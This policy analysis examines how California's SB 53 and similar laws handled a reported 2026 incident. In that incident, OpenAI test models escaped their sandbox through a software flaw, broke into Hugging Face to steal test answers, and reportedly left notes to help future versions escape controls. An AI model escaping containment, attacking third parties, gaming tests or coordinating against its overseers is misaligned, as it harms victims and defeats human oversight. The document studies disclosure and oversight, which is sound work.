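On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made both less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

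OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). This is probably because SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

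LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the hack would trigger a report under the California, New York or Illinois law. California's rule on models that deceive their developers might also apply, but that depends on records OpenAI holds, so outsiders can't easily check the state's conclusion.

If the state is right, OpenAI disclosed more than SB 53 required, which earns a 4. It admitted that its models had carried out the attack, named one of them and described the test. It was also under pressure, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, whose investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By then, OpenAI had attracted most of the bad publicity.

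OpenAI went beyond the law again in August, when it announced that Astra, a model it hadn't released, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 requires no public report on an unreleased model. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. The announcement counts against the prediction that developers will become vague as their models approach a danger threshold, although investors may have read it partly as an advertisement.

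Officials investigated the hack without waiting for an incident report:

- On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop this kind of test. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.
- Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced.
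- California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The fifteen attorneys general could ask precise questions because so much was already public. They listed eleven kinds of record, including notes that an AI agent had reportedly left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's controls. Several items quote OpenAI's announcement. Their list resembles a good FOI request, except that the answers will go to investigators who may never publish them.

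The hack also tested a statement OpenAI had made in its framework seven weeks earlier, that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections. According to the fifteen attorneys general, the models escaped by exploiting a software flaw, so the statement may well have been true in July. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI used a sandbox would have found nothing wrong.

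### Why the weak disclosures are weak

Shen and colleagues describe three ways data transparency laws fall short, all of which also apply to safety disclosures. The *specification gap* is between a law's goal and the information it requires. The *enforcement gap* is between the legal duty to disclose and what officials do to make companies comply and tell the truth. The *impact gap* is between disclosure and any change in what companies do or what the public understands.

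A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs a tool that searches the training data and returns a yes or no, but Shen and colleagues find that no current policy requires developers to provide one. OpenAI's low grades on outside evaluators and internal use also result from requirements that aren't specific enough. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and saying "we may solicit" expert input counts as such a description.

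California's legislature chose to require little of developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". SB 53's broader predecessor, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to disclose more about their testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho it was a mistake that the narrower law didn't cover the hack.

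The missing European training data summaries are mainly an enforcement problem, because the EU had already told developers what to publish. Such problems can last for years, as they did with US food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random testing, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

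SB 53 has a similar weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The prediction looks right so far, since a campaign group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and the victim discovered the Hugging Face hack.

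The impact gap is harder to measure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra and, according to The Next Web, began rewriting its safety rules. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53. But it took these steps after a hack that embarrassed the company, not after readers reacted to a framework or transparency report.

Stricter enforcement would therefore help in Europe, where officials can check summaries against the template and see which are missing or thin. It would do little about OpenAI's statement on outside experts, because the statement contains no promise that the company could break. California first needs to require specific facts, such as the names of the outside evaluators, the dates of their tests and what they found.

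### What one year of filings cannot show

One year of filings can't show how much of this disclosure the laws caused. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety policies voluntarily, and no comparable group of developers was exempt from the new laws. Anthropic argues that the main benefit of SB 53 is that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments later, when their models are more capable or competition is stronger. If so, the law would succeed by preventing future cutbacks, and it is too early to tell whether it will.

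The public also can't see the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers file with the state. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the Hugging Face hack. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the breakout in its summaries.

California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due by January 1, 2027, will leave out the hack if the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its interpretation of the law. The summary could then show zero incidents for 2026, even though an AI model escaped from a developer's control and attacked another company that year.

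It is also too early to tell whether developers report selectively, because readers would need to follow the same test across several models. The next Transparency Index could help measure the laws' effect, but only if its researchers keep enough of the 2025 indicators to compare disclosure before and after the laws.

It is also too early to know whether the filings will improve later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to help with a dilemma: lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The filings can help only if they contain facts that would change a lawmaker's mind. The Hugging Face hack changed the debate in California more than any required filing is known to have, and it became public outside the system SB 53 created.
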